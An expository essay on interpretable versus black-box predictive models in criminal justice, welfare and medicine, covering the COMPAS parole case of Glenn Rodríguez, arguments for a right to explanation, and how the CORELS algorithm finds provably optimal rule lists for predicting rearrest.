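# Interpretable and explainable models as an alternative to black-box AI, and what they do for human agency

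## What makes a model interpretable, explainable or opaque

Interpretable machine learning means building predictive models that people can read and check. A predictive model is a formula or procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction or score, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a released prisoner will commit another crime. Banks, hospitals, courts and benefit offices rely on such scores to make decisions about people. Many of the models are opaque, or "black boxes", because they are too complicated for anyone to follow or because their owners keep the workings secret. Some researchers try to explain black boxes after the fact, using a separate method. Others try to build models that need no separate explanation, and supporters of this approach argue that decisions about liberty, health or money should use those models instead.

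### The Rodríguez case

In July 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison since his arrest at sixteen for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but the board's reasons included his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial tool best known for estimating the chance that a person will reoffend. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

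The score came from a questionnaire that a prison employee had filled in. Question 19 asked, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?", and the employee had wrongly ticked "yes". Rodríguez found the error because he could see the answers, but he couldn't tell how much it mattered because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now equivant), treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret. So he compared results with other inmates. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man had a "yes" on that question changed to "no", with nothing else altered, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

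The employee agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score, and Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old one. The board released him anyway. In Wexler's shorter account, The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error at all. The two accounts are consistent if he had good evidence from other men's scores but could not prove the effect on his own score.

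A correct score might not have freed him in 2016. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of New York parole denials, and in 85 percent of them the person had a low COMPAS risk score for violence and arrest. The sample is not representative and leaves out everyone the board released, but it shows that commissioners often refuse parole to people with low scores. COMPAS has stayed in use. A Fordham Law News notice headed *Times Union* (2023) reported that a law professor was still criticizing the New York board for relying on it. Severson's draft *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) assessed four years of COMPAS predictions at a county jail.

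### How a model learns, and how developers test it

A feature is one fact about a case that a model takes as input. The answer to question 19 was a feature, and so is a person's age. The simplest models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here the x's are the features and the w's are the weights. In training, a program searches for the weights that give the smallest error on past cases with known outcomes. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in those cases and then do badly on new ones, so developers set some cases aside before training, called held-out test data, and test the finished model on them. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers usually split a single pool of cases at random, so a good test result is evidence only about new cases of the same kind. It doesn't show that the model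 will work at a different prison, or at the same prison after a change in policy.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of performance on test data. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a tool gives scores of 8 and 4 to two released prisoners who later reoffend, and scores of 6 and 2 to two who don't. There are four ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in three of them (all but 4 against 6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

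In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant cites an AUC of 0.70 as an increasingly accepted standard for criminal justice tools and says that COMPAS meets it. Ties aside, a tool at that standard ranks three in ten pairs wrongly. The AUC also describes a whole group of cases, so a tool could reach 0.70 or 0.90 even if one man's file contained a wrong answer to question 19. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to this kind of gap, because measures such as the AUC are calculated only from predictions and outcomes, and people often care about something that these leave out.

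### Secrecy and complexity

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and two co-authors tried to work out the COMPAS formula from public records. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, begin with the company's own guide for practitioners. Staff collect 137 items of information about a person. The software combines some of these into subscales, such as "history of violence", and then adds up the subscales and two ages, each with its own weight. For violent reoffending the guide gives a formula of this form:

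raw score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

A last step converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population. The company does not publish the weights. It objects to the figure of 137 because most of the items measure a person's needs, and it says the risk score has six inputs. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to the company and other commentators, accepts that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137. Much of the remaining gap between six and 26 may come from how the inputs are counted, because one subscale combines several answers.

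Outsiders could test the published formula. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, because the subscales can only add to it. If each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount, a plot of these lowest scores against age should form a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve in data from Broward County, Florida. They had to assume that such people exist at nearly every age, which they could only partly check. The company replied that its guide was an informal description for practitioners, not a technical specification. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the actual formula.

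Yet COMPAS does not seem hard to understand. Experts designed it by hand from criminological theory, and Rudin and colleagues report that the company describes it as logistic regression (a weighted sum that a standard curve turns into a probability) on a small set of features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) therefore separates two kinds of black box. Some models are too complicated for a human to comprehend. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation, are the standard example. Others, including COMPAS, are proprietary, and a model can be both.

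Disclosure can remedy secrecy, but it does much less for complexity. When PredPol, a company that forecasts where crimes will occur, published a general description of its algorithm in 2016, independent researchers rebuilt the algorithm and showed that it could repeatedly send police back to neighbourhoods they already watched heavily. But a defendant who received every weight in a large neural network would still not know why his score was high. He would need a different model or a reliable explanation of the one in use. Disclosing a complicated model still lets outsiders see which features it uses and run it on their own cases, whereas the owner of a secret model may not let them run it at all. Rudin adds that secrecy can encourage complexity, because rivals could easily reconstruct a short secret formula from its outputs, which gives a seller a reason to make the formula longer.

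A model can also be open to some people and secret from others. The company maintains that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. The people being scored don't have that access, and in practice neither do some of the people who rely on the scores. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked. "Few answers were available," Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote, in a passage that the UCLA Law Review's *Injustice Ex Machina* quotes.

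### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, writes that the design of such models makes them easy to describe accurately and easy to alter. His standard example is a weighted sum in which most of the weights are zero. A reader can work out a prediction from the model itself by going once through the few features with nonzero weights.

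A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One of the oldest methods is the partial dependence profile, which works as follows. Take a trained model and a set of past cases. Set one feature, say age, to 20 in every case, leave all the other features as they were, run the model on each case and average the predictions. Repeat with age at 21, 22 and so on, and plot the averages. For the feature d, with N past cases and a model f, the height of the plot at the value x is

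PDP(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(x, the other features of case i)

The method is attractive because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that someone can run. For Lipton, one advantage of post-hoc methods in general is that people can use them without giving up accuracy. Other post-hoc methods highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, retrieve similar past cases, or generate a sentence of justification.

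An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and it can sound plausible without being faithful. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chooses the moves and another puts the strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its explanations may sound sensible whatever the first model is doing. He notes that the same may be true of people, since we may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

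Researchers use these words loosely. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. An interpretable model shows both, so by these definitions it is also explainable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, ten years after Lipton made the same complaint. From here on, "explainable model" means only an opaque model that comes with a post-hoc explanation.

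### What it means to follow a model

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a person might follow a model. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that the person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from the input to the prediction. A person can do this with a weighted sum of five features but not with one of five thousand, although the mathematics is the same. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) are inherently interpretable. A very long rule list could be harder to follow than a small neural network. A person can also follow a single decision without following the whole model. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each case takes only one path, so a loan applicant could check her own path without understanding the whole tree.

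Decomposability is a weaker requirement: each part of the model (each input, weight and calculation) should have a meaning that a person can state, even if nobody can hold all the parts in mind together. The features must then make sense on their own, which rules out many that engineers construct to raise accuracy. Even a readable weight can mislead, because its meaning depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight of flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

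Algorithmic transparency, the third of Lipton's senses, concerns only how the model learned. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single best set of weights, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee is useful to a developer who must retrain a model every month on new data. It would not have helped Rodríguez, who needed to understand the model's parts well enough to know how one answer affected one score.

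The three terms are still in use, but their meanings have changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output and leaves out training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that anyone who can follow a model as a whole can also follow its parts. That holds only if following a model means more than doing its arithmetic. Anyone can add up three features labelled V1, V2 and V3 and learn nothing about why the total is high.

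### Who is reading

A model that is clear to its developer may be useless to the person it scores. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that interpretability has no meaning without a specified reader, and they sort readers by role. Four roles matter most here. The developer builds the model and wants to find its faults. The decision-maker must decide whether to act on the model's output. The affected person is the subject of the decision and may want to know the reason for it, contest it, or learn what to change. The auditor examines the system from outside, for a regulator, a court or one of the parties. In a bail hearing, the developer is a software company, the decision-maker is the judge and the affected person is the defendant. If the case goes to appeal, the defendant's lawyers become auditors.

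Tomsett and colleagues add two roles that are easy to overlook, operators and data-subjects. Operators enter the data and pass on the result. At a bank, the operator may be a clerk who reports a refusal under a rule that senior staff wrote. In the Rodríguez case, the operator was the employee who ticked the box. Data-subjects are the people whose past records were used to train the model, often without their knowledge. The roles can be hard to assign. For a system that recommends a treatment, the group debated whether the doctor or the patient is the decision-maker, and listed both.

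A person's role does not determine what they can understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes schemes that conflate role with expertise, because an auditor may want the level of detail a developer uses without having a developer's training, and one person may hold several roles. Rodríguez, for example, was the affected person but also did an auditor's work, using a few other men's score sheets.

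### Rudin's thesis

Rudin argued in a paper circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models from the start. She offers no universal test of interpretability, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. A small number of features is a good guide for tables of meaningful facts, since people can handle only about seven items at once, but counting pixels would be pointless for images. Interpretable models are usually constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the subject.

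Her central argument is a dilemma about explaining a black box, f, with a simpler model, g, that is supposed to reproduce f's outputs. If g matches f in every case, f is unnecessary because g could replace it. If g matches f in only 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong. The reader cannot tell which, and so has no firm basis for trusting either the explanation or the black box.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produced them. In American criminal records, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation that refers to race could correctly predict nearly all the outputs of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica mistook such an explanation for a faithful one in 2016, when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS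 depended on race.

The dilemma applies only to explanations that stand in for the black box by copying its outputs. A narrower explanation, such as telling an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have brought approval, is not meant to replace the model, so Rudin needs a different argument against it. Her thesis also depends on accurate interpretable models existing. She reports that a few simple rules predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, and she expects such models to exist in many fields where the features are meaningful. She allows that some high-stakes task may require a complete black box, though she had not yet come across one.

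## What people must be able to know and do to keep control of a decision

Rudin's dilemma, which concerns whether people can trust an explanation of a black box, rests on the assumption that they need to understand the model. Someone could object that an accurate score is good enough even if no one understands it. Philosophers who reject that objection appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to form their own values and live by them. Two of the fullest versions of this argument discuss a system for rating schoolteachers in Washington, D.C.

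The system, IMPACT, relied heavily on a "value-added" model, meant to isolate each teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5 percent in 2011. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain it. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could defend rating people with a measure they could not explain.

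### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) starts from the idea that a right limits decision-makers' discretion. Because such limits are a burden, anyone who proposes one must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden.

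The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities. Representation is the ability to present one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Agency, in her narrow sense, is the ability to learn what the rules reward and act on it, as a student does who spends years qualifying for a job. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Agency depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to plan for years around a rule if a clerical error could ruin the plan and nobody would fix it.

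This interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and facts is spread across many offices. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid it, like a court, or if it distributes something too important to give up, like work. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions exercise power legitimately only if the people under them can follow the rules and correct mistakes. Punishment is the clearest case, since most people accept that a state may punish only those who had a chance to obey the law. Opacity removes that chance, even when no computer is involved. Her opening example is Kafka's Josef K., whom the authorities execute without telling him the charge.

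It is harder to show that people need explanations, and not just evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the employers' personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. Nobody ever gave Behm an explanation, so the evidence seems to have been enough for a complaint, but his father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a feature is objectionable unless they know why the institution uses it. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score may not know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

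An explanation should contain different things depending on its use. To influence a rule or challenge a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. To plan, they need a causal explanation, which gives the rule and some general facts about what causes the result it rewards. For instance, a borrower needs to know what tends to make people repay their loans.

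The main difficulty is cost, because a simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while a detailed and personal one may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts, such as welfare caseworkers, who help people use it. A general description was enough for people to correct mistakes made by an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A fruit picker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would record an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to owe money for the months when she had no work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without details of how the system had handled their own case.

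Vredenburgh therefore asks for less than Rudin. She would let an institution use a complex algorithm to make decisions and simpler rules to explain them. She calls such explanations cheap, citing methods that build a simple copy of a black box. But Rudin's dilemma applies to these copies, and Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. When an institution distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to follow the rules. Her position on punishment and welfare is therefore close to Rudin's. For benefits such as job offers, she accepts rougher explanations as long as the competitors are equally well placed to understand them.

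### Explanation as respect and explanation as a tool

Vredenburgh treats an explanation as a means to an end, but Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) that institutions may owe people an explanation even if those people can do nothing with it.

They begin with a more general test, under which an institution may subject people to a system only if principles they could all reasonably endorse would allow it. Whether a system passes depends on how reliable it is, whether people are responsible for what it measures, how high the stakes are, and whether it burdens some people more than others without justification. IMPACT does badly on this test because teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores, according to the American Statistical Association, and a lack of air conditioning in the classroom may lower a teacher's results. These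 problems have nothing to do with opacity, so a value-added model that every teacher understood perfectly could still fail the test.

Rubel and colleagues treat the lack of information as a separate wrong and illustrate it with two background checks. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because ChoicePoint, a screening company, had confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. A screening product called CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying record, but not what the record was. No court had convicted Mikhail of a crime. The manager, who knew no more than Arroyo did, refused to let him move in.

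Taylor argues mainly from practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's own plans and values. On this ground, a person has a claim to information about a system if it has restricted her practical agency, the effects weigh heavily on an important part of her life, and the information would help her to act and to correct or soften those effects. Her claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is presented as judging her by things she is responsible for. A companion principle gives her a claim to correct false data.

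Arroyo's claim rests on cognitive agency, the ability to understand and evaluate what happens in one's life. High stakes are enough to support a claim of this kind. She learned the reason for the refusal too late to make use of it, and until then she couldn't judge what had happened to her family. The book compares withholding such facts to a benevolent lie, which can wrong a person even if it doesn't change what she does. Weightier considerations can override both kinds of claim.

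A claim to an explanation is easier to establish when it is based on respect for the person than when it is based on the person's use for the explanation, but it also takes less to satisfy. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the Wisconsin courts respected Eric Loomis's cognitive agency, even though he never saw the COMPAS formula, because the sentencing court gave reasons of its own. This conclusion holds only if those reasons determined the sentence. If the score led the judge to the sentence and the reasons came afterwards, the judge's explanation was unfaithful. To decide whether and how to appeal, Loomis would also have needed proof that his data were correct, evidence that the tool was valid for his case, and some account of why he got his score.

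Some philosophers deny that there is a general right of either kind. According to MINT Research's summary of *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument is a good reason to work out what information each task requires before demanding explanations in every case.

### What each person must be able to do

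Some tasks require people to see the whole model, at least in outline, while others require only the reasons for a single decision or evidence that the model works.

| Who | What they must be able to do | Information they need | What must be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Understand what happened | That someone used a model, its known weaknesses, the main factors | Reasons for the case |
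| Affected person | Correct a wrong fact | The facts on file and the score with the fact corrected | Reasons for the case |
| Affected person | Plan ahead | The rule, and what tends to produce the result it rewards | Whole model, in outline |
| Affected person | Challenge the rule | The features, and why each is relevant | Whole model |
| Decision-maker | Decide whether to rely on the model at all | Test results on similar cases | Evidence that it works |
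| Decision-maker | Depart from it in one case | What the model took into account and what it left out | Reasons for the case |
| Public | Allow or forbid the model | Error rates, overall and by group, compared with the alternative | Evidence that it works |
| Public | Debate what should count | The features, their effects and the reasons for them | Whole model |

Correcting a wrong fact takes little knowledge of how a model works. In the Rodríguez case, the company could have changed the answer to question 19 and run the software again without revealing any of the model's weights. Some models make such corrections difficult. Houston's schools rated teachers with a value-added model in which each teacher's score depended on data about all the others. The district refused to correct known errors because it would have had to repeat the analysis for the entire district, which was costly and could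 have changed everyone else's score. If the model had added up points for each teacher separately, the district could have corrected an error by redoing that teacher's sum.

Planning takes more than reading the model, even an interpretable one. A model learns which features correlate with an outcome, and a feature may predict repayment without causing it. A loan applicant can see from a readable model what would raise her score, but she needs other evidence to know what would make her better at repaying a loan. Hattab (2026) gives a medical example in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor who sees a high attribution for fever learns that the model associates fever with the disease, but not whether the fever causes the disease or both have some other cause. For this reason, Vredenburgh says that institutions must do social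 science to produce causal explanations.

The decision-maker needs the means to intervene as well as information. Hattab argues that a person controls a system only if they can form an intention, carry it out, and see and understand the result. His example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operators, who were used to frequent minor faults, repeated the lethal dose. Hattab proposes letting users override a decision, add information, or tell the system to ignore a feature and run again. A judge who receives only a score from 1 to 10 can ignore it, but she cannot tell that it already includes the prior arrests she plans to consider, so she may count them twice.

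People have an interest even in systems that never score them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. White users had little personally at stake, but Rubel and colleagues argue that citizens need such facts to judge how their society treats people. According to MINT Research's summary of his paper on democratic duties of explanation, Seth Lazar holds that people in general must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. Procedures for this already exist. When an American agency proposes a rule, it must publish its reasons and invite comments. Vredenburgh points out that few people could comment usefully if an agency gave no reasons and simply asked, for example, how internet providers should treat data.

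### London's case for accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argues that it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He uses examples like aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, which has stabilized patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. If an interpretable model is less accurate than the alternative, some patients diagnosed with it will get a wrong diagnosis that they could have avoided. Without good evidence of a compensating benefit, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it.

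He also thinks that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. He would restrict each black-box model to tasks on which developers have proved its accuracy, and test it against standard care in trials that measure patients' health.

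London's argument is convincing about whether to rely on a model at all, because that is a question of evidence. It is less convincing about correcting a fact or challenging a rule, because evidence about patients in general doesn't reveal an error in one patient's file. The argument also depends on someone being able to observe the results. A doctor can usually see whether a drug is helping and stop it if it isn't, but a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court.

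Hatherley and colleagues challenge the argument within medicine itself. A model's accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with its output, and people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they find it opaque. A made-up example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose doctors are right in 75 cases out of 100 on their own, a black box in 90 and an interpretable model in 85. If doctors follow the black box in 40 percent of cases and the interpretable model in 90 percent, and whether they follow it has nothing to do with whether it is right, then

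black box: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81 correct

interpretable model: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75 = 84 correct

The less accurate model gives the better result. The user's aims also matter. In a study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and they did not think it had to be very accurate. Knowing why the software had picked an area may have been more useful to them than greater accuracy.

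This reply shows what could happen, but how often it happens depends on how doctors behave. A readable model might also persuade a doctor to accept bad advice, which experiments would need to test, and doctors might learn to follow a black box after seeing good trial results. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that an interpretable model may do better in some cases, and they accept that black boxes could bring medicine large benefits. They and London agree on more than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests, since both want evidence about patients' health as well as about predictions. If Rudin is right that an interpretable model can often match a black box, little of their disagreement remains.

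### Whether human decision-makers are any more transparent

A judge is also a black box in some ways. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics who overestimate how transparent people are hold machines to an unrealistic standard as a result. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is that transparent, nobody should be concerned with making it more so.

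The first premise has some support from psychology. Young (2022), reporting for the British Psychological Society on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, writes that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. The demand for transparent models could still be reasonable. A court may well be able to buy a model whose reasoning it can inspect, even though it cannot inspect a judge's reasoning in the same way. If transparency is valuable and a model can provide it at low cost, the fact that judges cannot is no reason to do without it. Vredenburgh similarly says that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explaining an algorithm takes fewer resources.

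A human official also differs from a model in that a lawyer can question her and put a new fact to her, and she can lose her job over a bad answer. Rubel and colleagues add that people have long practice in dealing with one another's arbitrary decisions but no comparable sense of how software goes wrong. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in some kinds of situation. Vredenburgh doesn't need one, because the right to explanation she defends applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque models.

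Zerilli and colleagues are still right that a model should be compared with the official it replaces. If that official could not explain their decisions, nobody should reject the model for failing to give a complete causal history of each output. American discrimination law deals with hidden human motives by requiring employers to justify statistical patterns found in their decisions, and that method works on black boxes too.

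### Understanding without power

Catherine Taylor eventually learned that companies were confusing her with someone else, and she found at least ten more with inaccurate reports. One of them, PublicData.com, had a written policy of not changing records when people reported errors. Rodríguez's score also stayed uncorrected, even though the error was admitted. In both cases the error was known, but nobody had a duty to act on it.

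Vredenburgh therefore treats the right to explanation as one of several rights that depend on each other. A person can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeal, and an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one. People also need help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that contained only the words "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing.

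A rule can also be clear even though the person it affects can do nothing about it. The COMPAS questionnaire includes the age at which a defendant's parents separated and whether a parent was ever in jail. Publishing the weight of each answer would let citizens object to the questions, but the defendant could not change his answers. Vredenburgh thinks that when there are very few ways to get something people need, it may be better to create more of them than to give everyone better advice on how to compete.

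### When a decision calls for an interpretable model

Whether a decision calls for an interpretable model depends on the stakes, what people may need to contest, and how well anyone can check the outcomes. If little is at stake, evidence that the model works is enough. The stakes are high when a decision can do serious harm or withhold something a person is entitled to, and the person cannot practically avoid the institution that makes it.

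When the stakes are high, the next question is whether people will need to challenge the rule itself. Someone who disputes only a fact may only need a corrected file and a new score, and someone who disputes a diagnosis can ask another doctor to examine her. But a person who objects to what a model counts against him, or how much, has to know what it counts, and the model's test results don't show that. This is a strong reason to use an interpretable model, provided he has a way to appeal, which the institution should create first if none exists.

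Outcomes are easy to check if they appear soon and for everyone, whatever the decision was. Good test results can then justify a good deal of opacity in a model. They justify much less when the decision prevents people from observing the outcome, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. People then have to judge the model partly by its content, so they must be able to read it.

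By this test, a black-box model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs is defensible if it has performed well in trials, because a specialist can examine the same eye. Pretrial detention calls for an interpretable model by every criterion. Consumer credit does too in most cases, although the harm is usually smaller. Teacher ratings like IMPACT also have high stakes, and teachers have good reason to contest the rule. But if the scores don't reliably measure teaching, an interpretable version would make that easier to prove without fixing it.

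## Building rules and point scores that can be checked by hand

Pretrial detention and most consumer credit call for models that people can read. In both fields, the data about a person are usually a table of meaningful features, such as age, prior offences or missed payments. Developers can choose among three simple kinds of model for such data. A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first statement that fits a case determines the prediction. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. A point score adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into an estimated risk.

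People have made models like these by hand for about a century. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners from 0 to 21 to estimate their chances on parole, and since 1952 doctors have used the Apgar score to judge the condition of newborns. More recently, computer scientists have written programs that use past cases to find the best short model. Rudin helped develop several of these programs.

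### Balancing errors against length

Most of these programs minimize a quantity of this form:

objective = share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each additional rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 percent of the training cases. The penalty applies to each leaf in a tree and to each feature that carries points in a point score. Without it, the program would keep adding rules that fit chance patterns in the training data.

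The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule, and this choice can determine which model is selected. Suppose a list of three rules gets 330 of 1,000 training cases wrong and a list of eight rules gets 300 wrong. The short list has the lower objective when λ is 0.01 (0.36 against 0.38), but the long list does when λ is 0.005 (0.340 against 0.345).

Finding the best model is hard because there are so many candidates. One experiment on rearrest used about 122 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". A program could combine these into about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. Older programs for growing trees, such as CART and C4.5, avoid the problem by being greedy. They pick the question that looks best at each step and never revise earlier choices, although they may cut branches off at the end. They are fast, but nobody can tell how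 far their trees are from the best possible ones. If a greedy program produces a poor short model, it may have missed a better one.

### How CORELS proves that a rule list is the best

CORELS, short for "Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists", finds the best rule list and can prove that it is the best. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and discards any beginning that cannot lead to the best list (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*).

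The method works because the first matching rule decides each case. If the opening rules get a case wrong, no later rule can put it right. The errors of the opening rules, plus λ for each of them, are therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that starts that way:

lower bound = share of cases the opening rules get wrong + λ × number of opening rules

In the example of 1,000 cases with λ at 0.01, the best list so far might score 0.36. An opening of two rules that already gets 345 cases wrong has a lower bound of 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365, so CORELS can discard it and every continuation. With 122 conditions, that removes 120 lists of three rules, 14,280 lists of four and many more longer lists. An opening with 335 errors has a lower bound of 0.355, which is below 0.36. But a third rule would raise the bound to at least 0.365, so CORELS can still discard every longer list that begins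 with this opening.

CORELS uses other shortcuts to remove more candidates. A rule that applies to less than a share λ of the cases can never correct enough errors to offset the penalty for adding it. If two openings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS needs to continue only the more accurate one. When people with identical features had different outcomes, every list must get some of them wrong, which raises the lower bound.

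The search ends when CORELS has examined or discarded every list, which proves that the best one found is optimal. The proof can take much longer than finding the list. On records of police stops in New York, with 46 conditions and λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and needed 70 seconds to prove it optimal. With λ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it needed about a minute to find the best list and 27 minutes for the proof.

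The proof applies only to the training cases, the conditions the developer supplied and the chosen λ. Someone could still find a better list by measuring something new about each person. The proof also doesn't show how well the list will work on new cases, so developers need to test it on held-out data.

### A short rule list for rearrest, compared with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected. They used 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, and tried to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. About 46 percent were. A typical list from CORELS was:

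1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

To test the method, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. On average, the lists were right in 66.5 percent of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0 percent, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. They also tried eight standard methods, including some that produce black boxes, and found no statistically significant differences among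 all the methods.

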